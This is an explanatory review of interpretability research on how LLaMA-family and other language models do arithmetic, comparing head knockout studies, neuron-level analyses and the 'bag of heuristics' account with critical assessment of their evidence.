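Some evidence also suggests that other models don't work this way. In GPT-NeoX-20B, Baeumel and colleagues found neither operand among the top predictions after any MLP layer. The two results are compatible, because Baeumel and colleagues decoded the whole residual stream and ranked every token, whereas Zhang and colleagues decoded only what the layer adds and ranked only numbers. But there is no evidence yet that the pattern in "4 + 3 =" is typical, even of LLaMA 2.

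### Word problems, powers and the humanities

If the key heads are used for arithmetic in general, disabling them should also lower accuracy on questions that weren't used to find them. On SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems, disabling them lowered accuracy from 34.7% to 11.8%. That is a relative drop of 66%, close to the 69% on the study's own prompts.

Individual examples suggest how the model fails after the knockout. In one problem, Danny has 12 bottle caps and finds 53 more. The intact model starts its answer with a 6, for 65, but the damaged model starts with a 5. In another, a war starts in 1723 and lasts 5 years. The intact model completes the final year, "172", with an 8, and the damaged model completes it with a 3. Both wrong digits could be copied from the prompt, the 5 from 53 and the 3 from 1723, as if the model could still copy numbers but no longer combine them,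 though two examples can't establish that. The damaged model also got a three-digit sum and a sum of decimals wrong.

GSM8K is harder because its problems usually take several steps. Zhang and colleagues repeated the search on it, using counterfactuals that replace the request for a calculation. In a problem about a USB drive, for example, the counterfactual asks where the free gigabytes are instead of how many there are. Six of the ten strongest heads were the same as before, and the team knocked out the shared and unshared heads separately. This table shows relative drops in accuracy, and the last column converts them into approximate accuracies because LLaMA 2 7B solves only 14.6% of GSM8K before any heads are knocked out.

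| Heads knocked out | Drop on the study's own prompts | Drop on GSM8K | Accuracy left on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten from GSM8K | not reported | 65% | 5.1% |
| The six shared heads | 56% | 52% | 7.0% |
| The four found only on GSM8K | 2% | 26% | 10.8% |

The six shared heads attend to numbers and operators. In the USB question, head 13.11 attends to the "50" and head 11.8 to the "%" after it. The four heads that are not shared attend mainly to text, such as "GB" for head 19.6 and a full stop for head 29.5. Zhang and colleagues infer that word problems need both calculation, which the six shared heads serve, and comprehension, which the other four serve.

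The numbers fit that reading quite well. Disabling the six shared heads leaves the model able to solve 48% of the problems it solved before, and disabling the other four leaves 74%. If the two kinds of damage were independent, disabling all ten would leave 0.48 × 0.74, or 36%, which is a drop of 64%. The measured drop is 65%. But any two independent kinds of damage would combine this way, so the match doesn't show that one of them is damage to comprehension.

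The 26% also needs a comparison with random heads on the same problems, because longer problems may be easier to disrupt. Lan and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 7B questions such as which month comes nine months after April. Zeroing just three random heads made the model fail 12.6% of the questions it had answered correctly. Zeroing is the harsher method, but this result still makes 26% from four chosen heads less striking.

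For exponentiation, the search found the same five heads (11.8, 12.22, 13.11, 14.2 and 15.15) whether the prompt used "to the power of" or "^". Heads 11.8 and 14.2 attend to the operator, and the other three attend to the operands. Knocking out all five reduced accuracy by 66% with the symbol and 62% with the words. Three of the five are also in the top ten for the basic operations, so exponentiation relies on at least some of the same heads. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) later reported similar sharing of neurons between sums, code and word problems.

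To check that the knockout hadn't damaged the model's general language ability, the team tested it on the humanities questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Accuracy went from 42.9% to 42.6%. This rules out general damage, but humanities questions are unlikely to reveal whether the heads also do other work with numbers or ordered lists. Lan and colleagues found that at least one of them, head 16.0, which is in both top tens, also helps the model continue sequences. Removing it from the relevant circuits lowered performance by 27% on numerals and by 14% on months, which involve no arithmetic on digits. They couldn't tell what the head does from its attention pattern.

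### Heads that work through other heads

Path patching to the logits can only find heads that affect the logits directly or through MLP layers alone. A head that affects them only by changing a later head's input scores zero, because the method holds the later head fixed.

Zhang and colleagues stopped after one round of patching, which can miss heads that affect the output through other heads. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues' first round found the heads that copy a name to the output. They found the heads that steer those away from the wrong name only in a second round, when they patched the routes into the copying heads' queries. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes this repetition as normal practice, in which researchers find the heads that affect the logits, then the heads that affect those, and so on.

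Arithmetic in LLaMA 2 could well involve such earlier heads. The model reads 34 as two tokens, so it has to keep track of which digit is the tens and which is the units. In a story about Mary's apples, it may also have to mark which numbers belong to the question. Heads that did this at the number tokens would act through heads like 13.11 and go undetected.

The "under 5%" figure is therefore best read as a count of the heads that act directly at the last position. A small number is plausible for that step, because *All for One* removed nearly 60 of the 64 heads in the two layers of Llama 3 8B that bring in the operands, and the model kept about 95% accuracy.

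A whole circuit seems to need more than a few heads. When Lan and colleagues pruned LLaMA 2 7B to what it needs to continue sequences like "1 2 3", 80 to 90 heads remained for each type of sequence, or about 8% of the model's heads. Their single pass through the layers may have kept some heads unnecessarily. Still, one of the most important was head 5.25, which connects neighbouring members of a sequence and is well below the layers where Zhang and colleagues found any direct effect. Zhang and colleagues didn't try disabling everything except their key heads, so it is unknown how much arithmetic those heads could support without the rest.

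### Does an operand head carry an operand?

The names "operand head" and "operator head" come from attention patterns, and the patching experiment doesn't fully confirm them. "42 plus 34" and "42 nothing 34" contain the same numbers, so a head that copied the 34 in both would score zero in that experiment.

Heads 12.22 and 13.11 score high, so their output must depend on whether there is something to calculate. They may attend to the numbers less when the "plus" is missing, or the vector at "34" may be different, because that position comes after the "plus" and can take in information from it. The 42 comes before the "plus", so only its attention weight can change. In both cases the score reflects more than the delivery of a number, so the search may have missed heads that deliver numbers unconditionally. Swapping 34 for 31 and patching every head again would find them. Stolfo and colleagues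 did this for whole layers.

The knockouts help here because they erase the operands along with the operation, and the model fails as one would expect if it had lost them. But "carries the operands" may be too simple a description. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) broke the attention in Llama 3.1 8B into smaller units. Each unit active on sums fetched only certain operands, according to several unrelated rules. An operand head in LLaMA 2 might similarly be a bundle of narrower ones.

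A more demanding test of an operator head is to move its output from one prompt to another. If head 14.2 carries "addition" to the last position, moving its output from "7 plus 2" into "7 minus 2" should push the answer from 5 towards 9. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran tests of this kind on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, with arithmetic, comparisons, digit properties, dates and clock times. The heads he tested had passed the usual checks. Removing them hurt performance, and a simple classifier could read the type of task from their output. But none of them cleanly transferred an operation to another prompt.

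One case from Qwen shows why the controls matter. Moving the output of head 0.0 from a clock-time addition into a subtraction raised the log probability of the addition's answer by 1.21, but the rise was 1.34 when both prompts asked for the same operation. The head seems to have carried over general information about the source prompt, not an instruction to add.

Quirke's full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and LLaMA 2 wasn't among the models. He also chose heads by zeroing them at every position, which can pick out a first-layer head that has little in common with head 14.2. So his results don't refute the existence of an operator head in LLaMA 2, but they show that a head can be necessary and readable without holding an operation that works in another prompt. Attention to the word "plus" is weaker evidence of an operator head than either necessity or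 readability.

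## Heads that serve one operation in Llama 7B (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024)

If an attention head handles one operation, disabling it should damage that operation and leave the others intact. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, ran this test on all 1,024 heads of Llama 7B, the predecessor of LLaMA 2 7B. Disabling one head damaged division but barely affected addition, while disabling another did the reverse. They then traced the second head's effect to individual neurons in later MLP layers.

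The claim that division and addition use different heads is well supported. It is less clear that addition and subtraction also use different heads, and the claim that these heads store memorised one-digit facts has the weakest support.

### One head at a time

Yu and Ananiadou set each head's parameters to zero, one head at a time, and measured the model's accuracy on 1,600 two-digit questions. The questions used four wordings for each of the four operations and mixed numerals with number words. Zeroing a head removes its output at every position and along every path through the model. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, replaced a LLaMA 2 head's output only at the last position and blocked its effects through other heads.

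The intact model got 74.8% right. Zeroing any one of 976 of the 1,024 heads lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, so at most 48 heads (4.7%) had a larger effect. That share is close to the "under 5%" for LLaMA 2, although the two tests measure different things. Here are the accuracies, in percent, for the five heads that mattered most.

| Head zeroed | All | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
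|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 96.8 | 94.4 | 56.6 | 51.4 |
| 17.22 | 53.4 | 42.9 | 72.3 | 50.5 | 48.2 |
| 15.9 | 62.1 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 50.9 | 29.5 |
| 14.19 | 62.7 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 51.3 | 13.8 |
| 15.23 | 68.1 | 89.7 | 86.5 | 52.3 | 43.8 |
| 16.1 | 68.7 | 91.6 | 79.1 | 56.9 | 47.1 |

Zeroing head 17.22 more than halves accuracy on addition but lowers accuracy on division by only 3.2 points. Zeroing head 14.19 lowers accuracy on division by 37.6 points and on addition by only 4.3. The intact model already fails almost half of the division questions, but these two results can't both be explained by division being easily broken by any damage.

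Head 15.9 is also important but less selective, since zeroing it lowers accuracy on all four operations. No head in the table serves only multiplication. Yu and Ananiadou name head 20.18 as the most important for multiplication, but zeroing it removes only 7% to 11% of the model's accuracy on one-, two- and three-digit problems. They leave open why the effect is so small. Multiplication may use more heads, so that losing one matters less. This would fit with Zhang and colleagues, who found a larger number of key heads for multiplication in LLaMA 2.

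GPT-J shows a similar split between subtraction and division. Zeroing head 13.9 lowers subtraction accuracy from 78.6% to 41.8%, and zeroing head 14.14 lowers division accuracy from 51.5% to 34.4%. Neither changes accuracy on the other operation by more than 1.5 points. Two earlier heads, 7.0 and 0.11, reduce multiplication accuracy most when zeroed. Since head 0.11 is in the first layer, it may help represent the numbers rather than multiply them.

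Removing any one of the five most important heads lowers GPT-J's accuracy on addition by at most 3 points. This fits the evidence in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that GPT-J spreads addition over more than a dozen heads, so the model can probably do without any single one.

### Do the heads store one-digit facts?

Longer sums contain one-digit sums, so damage to the model's knowledge of "5 + 2 = 7" would also damage "15 + 32 = 47". Yu and Ananiadou propose that this is what happens when they zero an arithmetic head. On one of the four wordings, zeroing head 17.22 removed 46.5% of the model's accuracy on one-digit addition, 58.4% on two-digit addition and 52.5% on three-digit addition. (These are relative losses, as are the remaining percentage losses in this section unless given in points.)

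They also compared predictions that need a carry with predictions that don't. The first digit of 15 + 37 is 5 because the units carry a 1 into the tens, whereas 15 + 32 needs no carry. Zeroing the top head removed 59.2% of the accuracy on additions without a carry and 57.1% on those with one, so the head doesn't serve only carrying. The losses for subtraction were less even, at 49.8% and 65.5%.

The results rule out a head that only handles carrying, but a head that only delivers an operand would produce the same pattern, because without the 5 the model can't work out 5 + 2, whether or not there is a carry. The architecture also makes a head poorly suited to storing sums. Once its attention weights are set, a head adds up separate contributions from each position, so it has no simple way to look up the pair "3 and 5" unless an earlier layer has already combined them. An MLP layer is better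 suited to such a lookup. Nikankin and colleagues reject memorisation as the explanation for arithmetic more generally, based on experiments with single neurons.

### Comparing neurons with and without the head

Llama 7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, or about 350,000 in total, so disabling them one by one would take too long. Comparative neuron analysis instead scores each neuron from its activation, then compares the scores with and without an important head.

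The score measures how much a neuron directly supports the model's predicted token $w$. Take the residual stream at the last position just after the attention heads of layer $l$ have added to it, and convert it into probabilities as if the network ended there. Then add the vector from neuron $n$ alone and see how much the log probability of $w$ rises:

$$I_n = \log p\left(w \mid h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + h_{post}^{n}\, v_{out}^{n}\right) - \log p\left(w \mid h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)}\right)$$

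Yu and Ananiadou computed this score for each neuron twice on the same question, once in the intact model and once with head 17.22 zeroed. They ranked the neurons by how far their scores fell, so the top neurons are those whose direct support for the answer depends most on the head. A neuron that works only by activating later neurons would get a low score, so finding those requires another step.

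For "3 + 5 =", these three neurons stood out. The arrows show the change when head 17.22 is zeroed.

| Neuron | Tokens it promotes | Activation | Score for "8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3696 in layer 28 | 8, eight, VIII, huit, acht | 6.21 → 0.95 | 0.82 → 0.13 |
| 7164 in layer 25 | six, eight, acht, Four, twelve | 8.44 → 2.08 | 0.31 → 0.07 |
| 5769 in layer 19 | eight, VIII, 8, III, huit | 3.79 → 1.28 | 0.20 → 0.06 |

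If the logarithms are natural, the first neuron multiplies the probability of "8" by about 2.3 in the intact model and by only 1.1 without the head. Yu and Ananiadou describe all three neurons as containing the concept "eight". The second looks more like a neuron for small even numbers, since it also promotes four, six and twelve. Several neurons that promote overlapping sets of numbers could together single out 8 without any of them storing the fact that 3 + 5 is 8.

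Yu and Ananiadou repeated the analysis for every one-digit addition and subtraction to check whether these neurons matter beyond one example. Disabling the top 99 neurons for each question reduced the model's accuracy to zero, while disabling all the other neurons in layers 17 to 31 reduced it by only 3.9%. Disabling just the top ten reduced accuracy by 68.4%, and disabling all but the top ten reduced it by 38.2%.

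These numbers are striking partly because the method picks a new set of neurons for each question, choosing ones that support that question's answer. Disabling them is bound to hurt the answer, while disabling the rest also removes support for other answers. So these results don't identify a single group of 99 neurons that does addition.

The same method was less successful for head 14.19 and division, where keeping only the top 99 neurons in the later layers still reduced accuracy by 48.7%. For subtraction in GPT-J, disabling the top 99 reduced accuracy by 58.4%, and keeping only those reduced it by 37.5%. The relevant later neurons therefore seem less concentrated, or harder for this method to find, outside addition and subtraction in Llama. The samples also look small, since the reported losses match whole numbers of questions out of 76 for Llama's addition and subtraction, 39 for its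 division and 24 for GPT-J's subtraction.

### Four stages from "3 + 5 =" to "8"

Yu and Ananiadou combined these results into a chain of four stages. Neurons in the early MLP layers add information to the vectors at "3" and "5", and early attention layers move this information to the last position. An arithmetic head, here 17.22, then activates neurons in later layers. The lower of these neurons activate the higher ones, and together they raise the probability of the answer, "8".

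Yu and Ananiadou found the early neurons by working backwards from neuron 5769 in layer 19, looking for neurons whose vectors would strongly activate it after passing through the matrices of an attention layer. One was neuron 4072 in layer 12. Its vector gives fragments such as "rd", "quarters" and "PO" when read directly through the unembedding matrix. After the attention layer 15 matrices transform the vector, its top tokens include "three", "III" and "triple". The initial vector for "3" behaves in much the same way, so here too a direct readout misses an operand that is present.

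A wider search covered the 176,128 neurons in layers 0 to 15. Yu and Ananiadou transformed each neuron's vector with the attention matrices and selected the neuron if at least two of the resulting top 50 tokens concerned numbers or operations. Disabling the 1,953 selected neurons removed 53.9% of the accuracy on one-digit addition and subtraction, compared with 2.6% for the same number of random neurons from those layers. This is good evidence that the selected neurons matter, but they could be needed for representing numbers in general, since the experiment didn't test whether the model could copy or compare numbers without them.

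The second stage has the least direct support. The transformed vectors show what early attention layers could pass on, but the analysis doesn't disable those layers to see whether the later neurons lose their input. The analysis also leaves the role of head 17.22 rather unclear. The head might rework operand information that early attention has already brought to "=", or it might fetch the operands itself, as some heads in LLaMA 2 appear to do. Its attention pattern would help to distinguish these possibilities, but the paper doesn't give one.

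The evidence for the third stage is stronger, and the comparison measures this stage more directly than the other three. Zeroing head 17.22 lowered the activations of the top 50 neurons by 60.4% and those of the top ten by 77.1%.

The evidence for the last stage depends heavily on the task. The vector that neuron 5769 adds in layer 19 points in a direction that activates the other two neurons in the example, and the vector from layer 25 also helps activate the neuron in layer 28. Across one-digit addition and subtraction, disabling the lowest of the top 99 neurons reduced the group's activations by 15.8%. The reduction was only 1.3% for division and 1.9% for subtraction in GPT-J. Yu and Ananiadou count these as replications, but such small effects give little reason to think that the later neurons depend much on one another there. They also applied the method to fine-tuning and pruning, where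 it is easier to test whether the located neurons are useful in practice.

### Why addition and subtraction look different here

Zhang and colleagues found almost the same key heads for addition and subtraction in LLaMA 2, while Yu and Ananiadou conclude that each head specialises in distinct operations. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because head 17.22 is the most important head for both addition and subtraction in Llama 7B, and Yu and Ananiadou assign it to both. It is unclear why zeroing this head lowers performance by 53.9 points on addition but only 22.1 on subtraction, while zeroing head 16.1 in Llama or 13.9 in GPT-J hurts subtraction more than addition.

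Some of this may come from differences between the models. Llama 7B and LLaMA 2 7B have the same layout, but separate training could have divided the work between their heads differently. None of the five heads in the Llama table is among the ten strongest in LLaMA 2, but different head numbers alone mean little because training doesn't tie a role to a particular number.

The wording of the questions matters. Averaged over all four wordings, zeroing head 17.22 removes 56% of the accuracy on two-digit addition and 23% on subtraction. On the single wording that Yu and Ananiadou used to compare problems of different lengths, the losses are 58.4% and 52.6%, so the head no longer looks much more important for addition than for subtraction. Division varies much less. Zeroing head 14.19 removes about 72% of the accuracy on that wording and 73% on average.

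Accuracy can also exaggerate a difference between operations, because the model's answer changes only when another answer's logit exceeds the right one's. As an invented example, suppose that zeroing a head reduces the right answer's lead by 3 logits on both addition and subtraction. If the lead was 2 on a typical addition question and 4 on a typical subtraction question, the model would fail most of the additions and still get most of the subtractions right. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the change in the right answer's logit. A difference in leads could account for part of the effect of head 13.9 in GPT-J, since the model starts with 78.6% accuracy on subtraction and 97.0% on addition and probably has smaller leads on subtraction. It doesn't explain heads 17.22 and 14.19 well, because zeroing them damages opposite operations.

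Zeroing a head, rather than replacing its output with the mean, may also have added to the measured effect. Yu and Ananiadou acknowledge that different interventions can give different results, and *The Readout Shortcut* found a large difference between the effects of these two methods on one Gemma head. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors, found that the two methods agreed in Qwen and Llama models. But the head effects in that comparison were all small, so it is weak evidence that the methods would agree for a head as influential as 17.22.

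The different heads for addition and division in Llama are therefore hard to dismiss as an artefact. For addition and subtraction, wording and the use of accuracy could explain much of the difference. Neither study measured both accuracy and logits for each operation after the same knockout, which would show how much of the difference these two factors leave unexplained.

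## Inside the MLP layers: many neurons with simple rules (Nikankin and colleagues, 2024)

One of the neurons that head 17.22 activates in Llama 7B promotes four, six, eight and twelve at once. Nikankin and colleagues found that neurons that promote several answers like this are common in the later MLP layers of Llama 3 8B. In work presented at ICLR in 2025, they matched thousands of neurons to simple rules, such as "the answer is between 150 and 180". They argue that the model reaches an answer by adding up small contributions from many of these neurons. They call this a "bag of heuristics", as opposed to an algorithm or a memorised table of sums.

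There is good evidence that many neurons behave roughly as the rules describe, although some of the rules are so broad that a neuron matching them means little. It is less clear that a bag of rules is an alternative to an algorithm.

### The circuit in Llama 3 8B

Each prompt consists of two operands from 0 to 300, an operator and "=", with no solved examples. Division means integer division, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11. For each operator, the team used 100 prompts to find the circuit and 100 others to evaluate it. The model answered all of these prompts correctly. The team patched each head and MLP layer at each position with its activation from a random prompt with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =" for "226 − 68 =". They scored the change with the indirect effect from Stolfo and colleagues.

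These pairs can differ in both operands and the operator, and the measured effect of each patch includes effects that pass through other heads. The search can therefore find heads that Zhang and colleagues' search in LLaMA 2 could miss.

The MLP layers had larger effects than the attention heads, in much the same places as in GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues then kept every MLP layer intact and looked for the smallest set of heads that preserved performance. They replaced each other head's output with its average over prompts from all four operations.

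| Operation | Heads needed | Faithfulness | Heads in addition to 2.2, 15.13 and 16.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 0.97 | 5.3, 5.31, 14.12 |
| Subtraction | 6 | 0.98 | 13.21, 13.22, 14.12 |
| Multiplication | 20 | 0.90 | 17 heads in layers 5 to 22 |
| Division | 6 | 0.96 | 5.31, 15.14, 18.16 |

Together these are 22 of the model's 1,024 heads. But the circuit also includes all the MLP layers, which hold most of the model's parameters. Multiplication needs the most heads, as it did in LLaMA 2.

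The model uses heads 2.2, 15.13 and 16.21 for all four operations. At the last position, head 16.21 attends to the first operand, head 2.2 to the operator and head 15.13 to the second operand. The layers of the two operand heads match those where Baeumel and colleagues found each operand arriving.

The vector at "68" could already contain information about the 226 and the minus sign. To test whether this matters, the team blocked the earlier attention into the positions these three heads read. The circuit performed as well as before. It therefore seems that each head passes on only information from the token it reads, and that the operands are first combined at the last position. This is stronger evidence than an attention pattern, although it comes from bare four-token prompts.

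The information a token provides includes the output of the first MLP layer, which depends only on the token itself. One neuron in this layer is active for numbers above 100, another for numbers that end in 8, and another for numbers near 17 or 170. Keeping 1% of the layer's neurons was enough for high faithfulness.

### From whole layers to 200 neurons

To see where the answer first appears, Nikankin and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that extract information from a vector, at every layer and position. The probes predicted the answer accurately only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards. With similar probes on the same model, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* found a more gradual rise in accuracy, which first passed 50% at layer 19 and peaked at 92% at layer 29, so the answer probably forms over many layers.

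The team next patched single neurons at the last position and ranked them by their average effect. For each operation, they kept the top 200 neurons in each of layers 16 to 31 (about 1.5% of each layer, or 3,200 neurons in total), and faithfulness stayed high when they set the rest to their average activations.

According to the paper, about 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it, but the overlap it reports suggests less separation. For an average pair of operations, 54% of the neurons important to either operation are important to both. With 3,200 important neurons per operation, that means the pair shares about 2,240, or 70% of each set. Addition and division seem to depend on different heads in Llama 7B, but in Llama 3 8B any two operations share most of their important later neurons.

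### Matching a neuron to a rule

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of operands and looked for patterns by eye. They settled on five families of rules. Here is one neuron from each, with some of the number tokens it promotes most.

| Family | Rule | Neuron | Tokens it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | sum from 240 to 270 | 9208 in layer 31 | 254, 255, 253, 256 |
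| Remainder | difference divisible by 8 | 1647 in layer 29 | 192, 384, 288, 576 |
| Digit pattern | tens digit of the sum is 6 | 2919 in layer 31 | 164, 163, 464, 363 |
| Equal operands | a number minus itself | 8806 in layer 30 | 0, 000, 006, 002 |
| Several results | quotient is 1, 2, 7 or 8 | 9306 in layer 24 | 8, 446, 770, 7 |

Rules based on ranges, remainders and digit patterns can apply to an operand as well as to the answer. The ranges have a few fixed widths, up to 100. The remainders come from dividing by any number from 2 to 9, or by 11, 13 or 15. A digit pattern fixes one or more digits of a three-digit number. Only division has rules with several unrelated results.

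All the neurons in the table are what the paper calls direct heuristics, because they promote answers that fit their rule. A single operand rarely determines the answer, so a neuron that depends on one operand is usually an indirect heuristic, which provides information for later layers. For example, neuron 1463 in layer 17 is active in additions where an operand leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5. Nine of the ten number tokens it promotes most end in 2, so it seems to describe the operand rather than support a particular sum.

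The team automated the matching. Suppose a rule covers $k$ prompts. Take the $k$ prompts on which the neuron is most active and find what share of them the rule covers:

$$\text{score} = \frac{|\text{prompts the rule covers} \cap \text{neuron's top } k \text{ prompts}|}{k}$$

For a direct heuristic, Nikankin and colleagues first multiply each activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives the right answer, so that the result measures how much the neuron contributes to that answer. A neuron matches a rule if its score is at least 0.6. With operands up to 300, for example, 4,216 subtractions have an answer from 150 to 180, so a neuron matches that rule if at least 2,530 of its top 4,216 prompts are among them. One neuron can match several rules, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one.

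### How weak votes can single out 158

The answer to "226 − 68 =" is 158. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, which leaves 31 candidates. Three more neurons, invented for this example but following rules from the same families, could narrow these further. One promotes even numbers, another promotes numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and the third promotes numbers with a tens digit of 5.

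| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Even | Remainder 3 | Tens digit 5 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| 168 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| 258 | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 153 | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| 156 | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| 157 | yes | no | no | yes | 2 |

Each rule alone allows many answers, but only 158 satisfies all four. If each vote adds 1 to a logit, 158 is about 2.7 times as likely as any candidate with three votes. Sixteen numbers between 0 and 999 get three votes, so 158 would be the most likely answer but still have a low probability. Hundreds of neurons with overlapping rules would widen the gap between 158 and the other candidates.

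If the rule that adds a vote for a tens digit of 5 fails in this example, 158 ties with 168 and 178, and the model needs another rule to separate them. With many more rules, losing one would usually lower the margin without changing the answer.

### Disabling the neurons behind a rule

If the labels describe what the neurons do, disabling all the neurons labeled with one rule should mainly affect the prompts that the rule covers. For each rule, Nikankin and colleagues set those neurons to zero and tested 100 prompts that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't. For most rules, accuracy fell further on the covered prompts. On the covered prompts, the average drop was 29%, from a starting accuracy of 95%.

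Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why accuracy doesn't fall to zero. Some neurons stay inactive on prompts that their rule covers, and several other rules support each answer. Both reasons are plausible, but they make the test fairly easy to pass, since almost any selective drop in accuracy would fit the account.

In their other knockout experiment, they started from a prompt instead of a rule. They used the operands and the correct answer to list the rules that apply, disabled the neurons with the highest matching scores for those rules, and checked whether the model still answered correctly. Accuracy fell much further than when they disabled the same number of neurons from rules that don't apply. The result held in all four models they studied (the others were Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J), although the effect was weaker in Pythia and GPT-J.

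This is a better test than choosing neurons by their activity on the question itself, as Yu and Ananiadou did for Llama 7B, because the labels predict in advance which neurons will matter for a prompt. The comparison is still somewhat lopsided, because the list uses the correct answer and the score for a direct heuristic counts how strongly the neuron promotes correct answers. As a result, the selected neurons tend to support 158, while the control neurons tend to support other numbers. A drop in accuracy confirms that the selected neurons help to write the answer, but it doesn't show that they use the rule to find it.

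### Wrong answers and earlier checkpoints

Llama 3 8B gets 97% of these additions right, but only 84% of the multiplications. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations for the errors. Too few rules might cover the prompt, or the neurons that should help might give the right answer too little support. They compared 50 prompts the model got right with 50 it got wrong.

The prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, which counts against a shortage of rules as the cause of the errors. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly higher on the prompts the model got right. This suggests that errors come from weak support for the right answer, but the evidence is thin because the difference is small and each group had only 50 prompts. Any neurons that write the answer would probably show a similar difference, because the model errs when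 another answer gets more support than the right one. Measuring how much the same neurons support the wrong answer would be more informative.

The team also tested whether a model starts with one method and replaces it with another during training. They looked for the rules in published copies of Pythia 6.9B at intervals of 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000 to the end at step 143,000. Neurons gradually acquired the labels they have in the finished model. At each checkpoint, the neurons that already had their final label accounted for an average of 79% of the labelled neurons' contribution. Disabling 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every checkpoint, while disabling randomly chosen labelled neurons reduced it far less.

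Nikankin and colleagues conclude on their project page that a separate algorithmic mechanism is unlikely. The checkpoints show that the model depended on broadly the same kind of neurons throughout the period studied, but they don't cover the first 16% of training, which the team left out because the model wasn't yet good at arithmetic. Disabling these neurons would also reduce accuracy to zero if an algorithm computed the result and passed it to them to be turned into a token.

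Pythia is also poor at arithmetic. The fully trained model gets 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions right. It gets 75% of the divisions right, but half of the division prompts have the answer 0. GPT-J gets 23% of the additions and 9% of the subtractions right. Since the team tested only prompts that the models answer correctly, the results for these two models cover a minority of the additions and subtractions. The two Llama models provide more relevant evidence about competent arithmetic.

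### What a threshold of 0.6 lets through

Nikankin and colleagues chose the threshold by manually estimating how many false and missed matches it produced. They note that the rules reflect patterns that people find easy to recognise. The threshold is much harder to meet for some rules than for others. If a neuron's activation is unrelated to a rule, its expected score equals the share of prompts that the rule covers. These shares are easy to calculate for operands from 0 to 300 with no negative answers.

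| Operation | Rule | Expected score of an unrelated neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | first operand divisible by 13 | 0.08 |
| Subtraction | answer from 150 to 180 | 0.09 |
| Addition | first operand even | 0.50 |
| Subtraction | answer from 0 to 100 | 0.56 |
| Division | answer from 0 to 100 | 0.997 |

A score of 0.6 is therefore strong evidence of a match on a narrow rule, but very weak evidence on a rule that covers half the prompts. The last row would give every division neuron a label if the program followed the published description exactly. The program must have been stricter in practice, because the paper shows a division neuron that matched no rule. Still, the table suggests that the 91% mixes good matches with fairly uninformative ones. Reporting how far each score exceeds its chance level would separate them.

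A neuron also has many rules it could match, and it needs to match only one. The remainder family alone has 83 rules for each operand and another 83 for the answer. Pure noise would almost never pass on a narrow rule, since each score draws on thousands of prompts. But if a neuron has a smooth or repeating response, one of the rules may well fit it roughly even if that rule misdescribes what the neuron does. It would help to know how many neurons outside the top 200 pass the same test.

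The share of labelled neurons also varies when other researchers apply the method. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* applied the same threshold to a smaller set of Llama 3 8B neurons that matter for sums, code and word problems alike. It labelled 594 of 784 addition neurons, all 733 multiplication neurons and only 424 of 768 division neurons. Multiplication neurons may be more regular, but they are also easier to label, because small products need small operands and broad operand ranges therefore cover much of the multiplication data.

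Even when a neuron matches a rule well, with a score of 0.6, 40% of the prompts that activate it most strongly fall outside the rule, and an equal number of prompts inside the rule activate it less strongly. Some of the "imperfect recall" to which the paper attributes wrong answers could arise because the rules only roughly describe the neurons.

### Could the rules themselves be an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues argue that the model does arithmetic using many memorised rules, which is something between running an algorithm and memorising answers. They have good reason to reject the idea that it stores each sum separately. There are 90,601 additions with operands from 0 to 300, but only 3,200 neurons support them, and a single rule such as "the sum is from 240 to 270" covers nearly 8,000 of these additions.

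Rejecting an algorithm is harder, because some exact methods would look like a collection of rules from the inside. Consider the remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13, all of which belong to the remainder family. Since 7 × 11 × 13 is 1,001, no two numbers from 0 to 1,000 have the same three remainders. The remainders of an answer also follow directly from those of the operands:

| | Divided by 7 | Divided by 11 | Divided by 13 |
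|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of 226 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Remainder of 68 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Remainder of 226 − 68 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

(In the first column, 2 − 5 is −3, and adding 7 gives 4.) The only number up to 1,000 with remainders 4, 4 and 2 is 158. A network could implement this with one group of neurons for each divisor, where each neuron promotes every number with a particular remainder. 158 is the only number that all three groups would promote. Someone who examined these neurons one at a time would find a bag of remainder rules, yet the method works for every sum in the range.

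Small networks seem to do something similar. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examines networks that learn addition in which totals wrap around, as hours do on a clock. Each neuron raises the logits of a set of roughly evenly spaced answers that includes the right one, and adding the neurons' outputs gives the right answer the highest logit. The paper calls this an algorithm and describes it as an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, the result behind the example with 7, 11 and 13.

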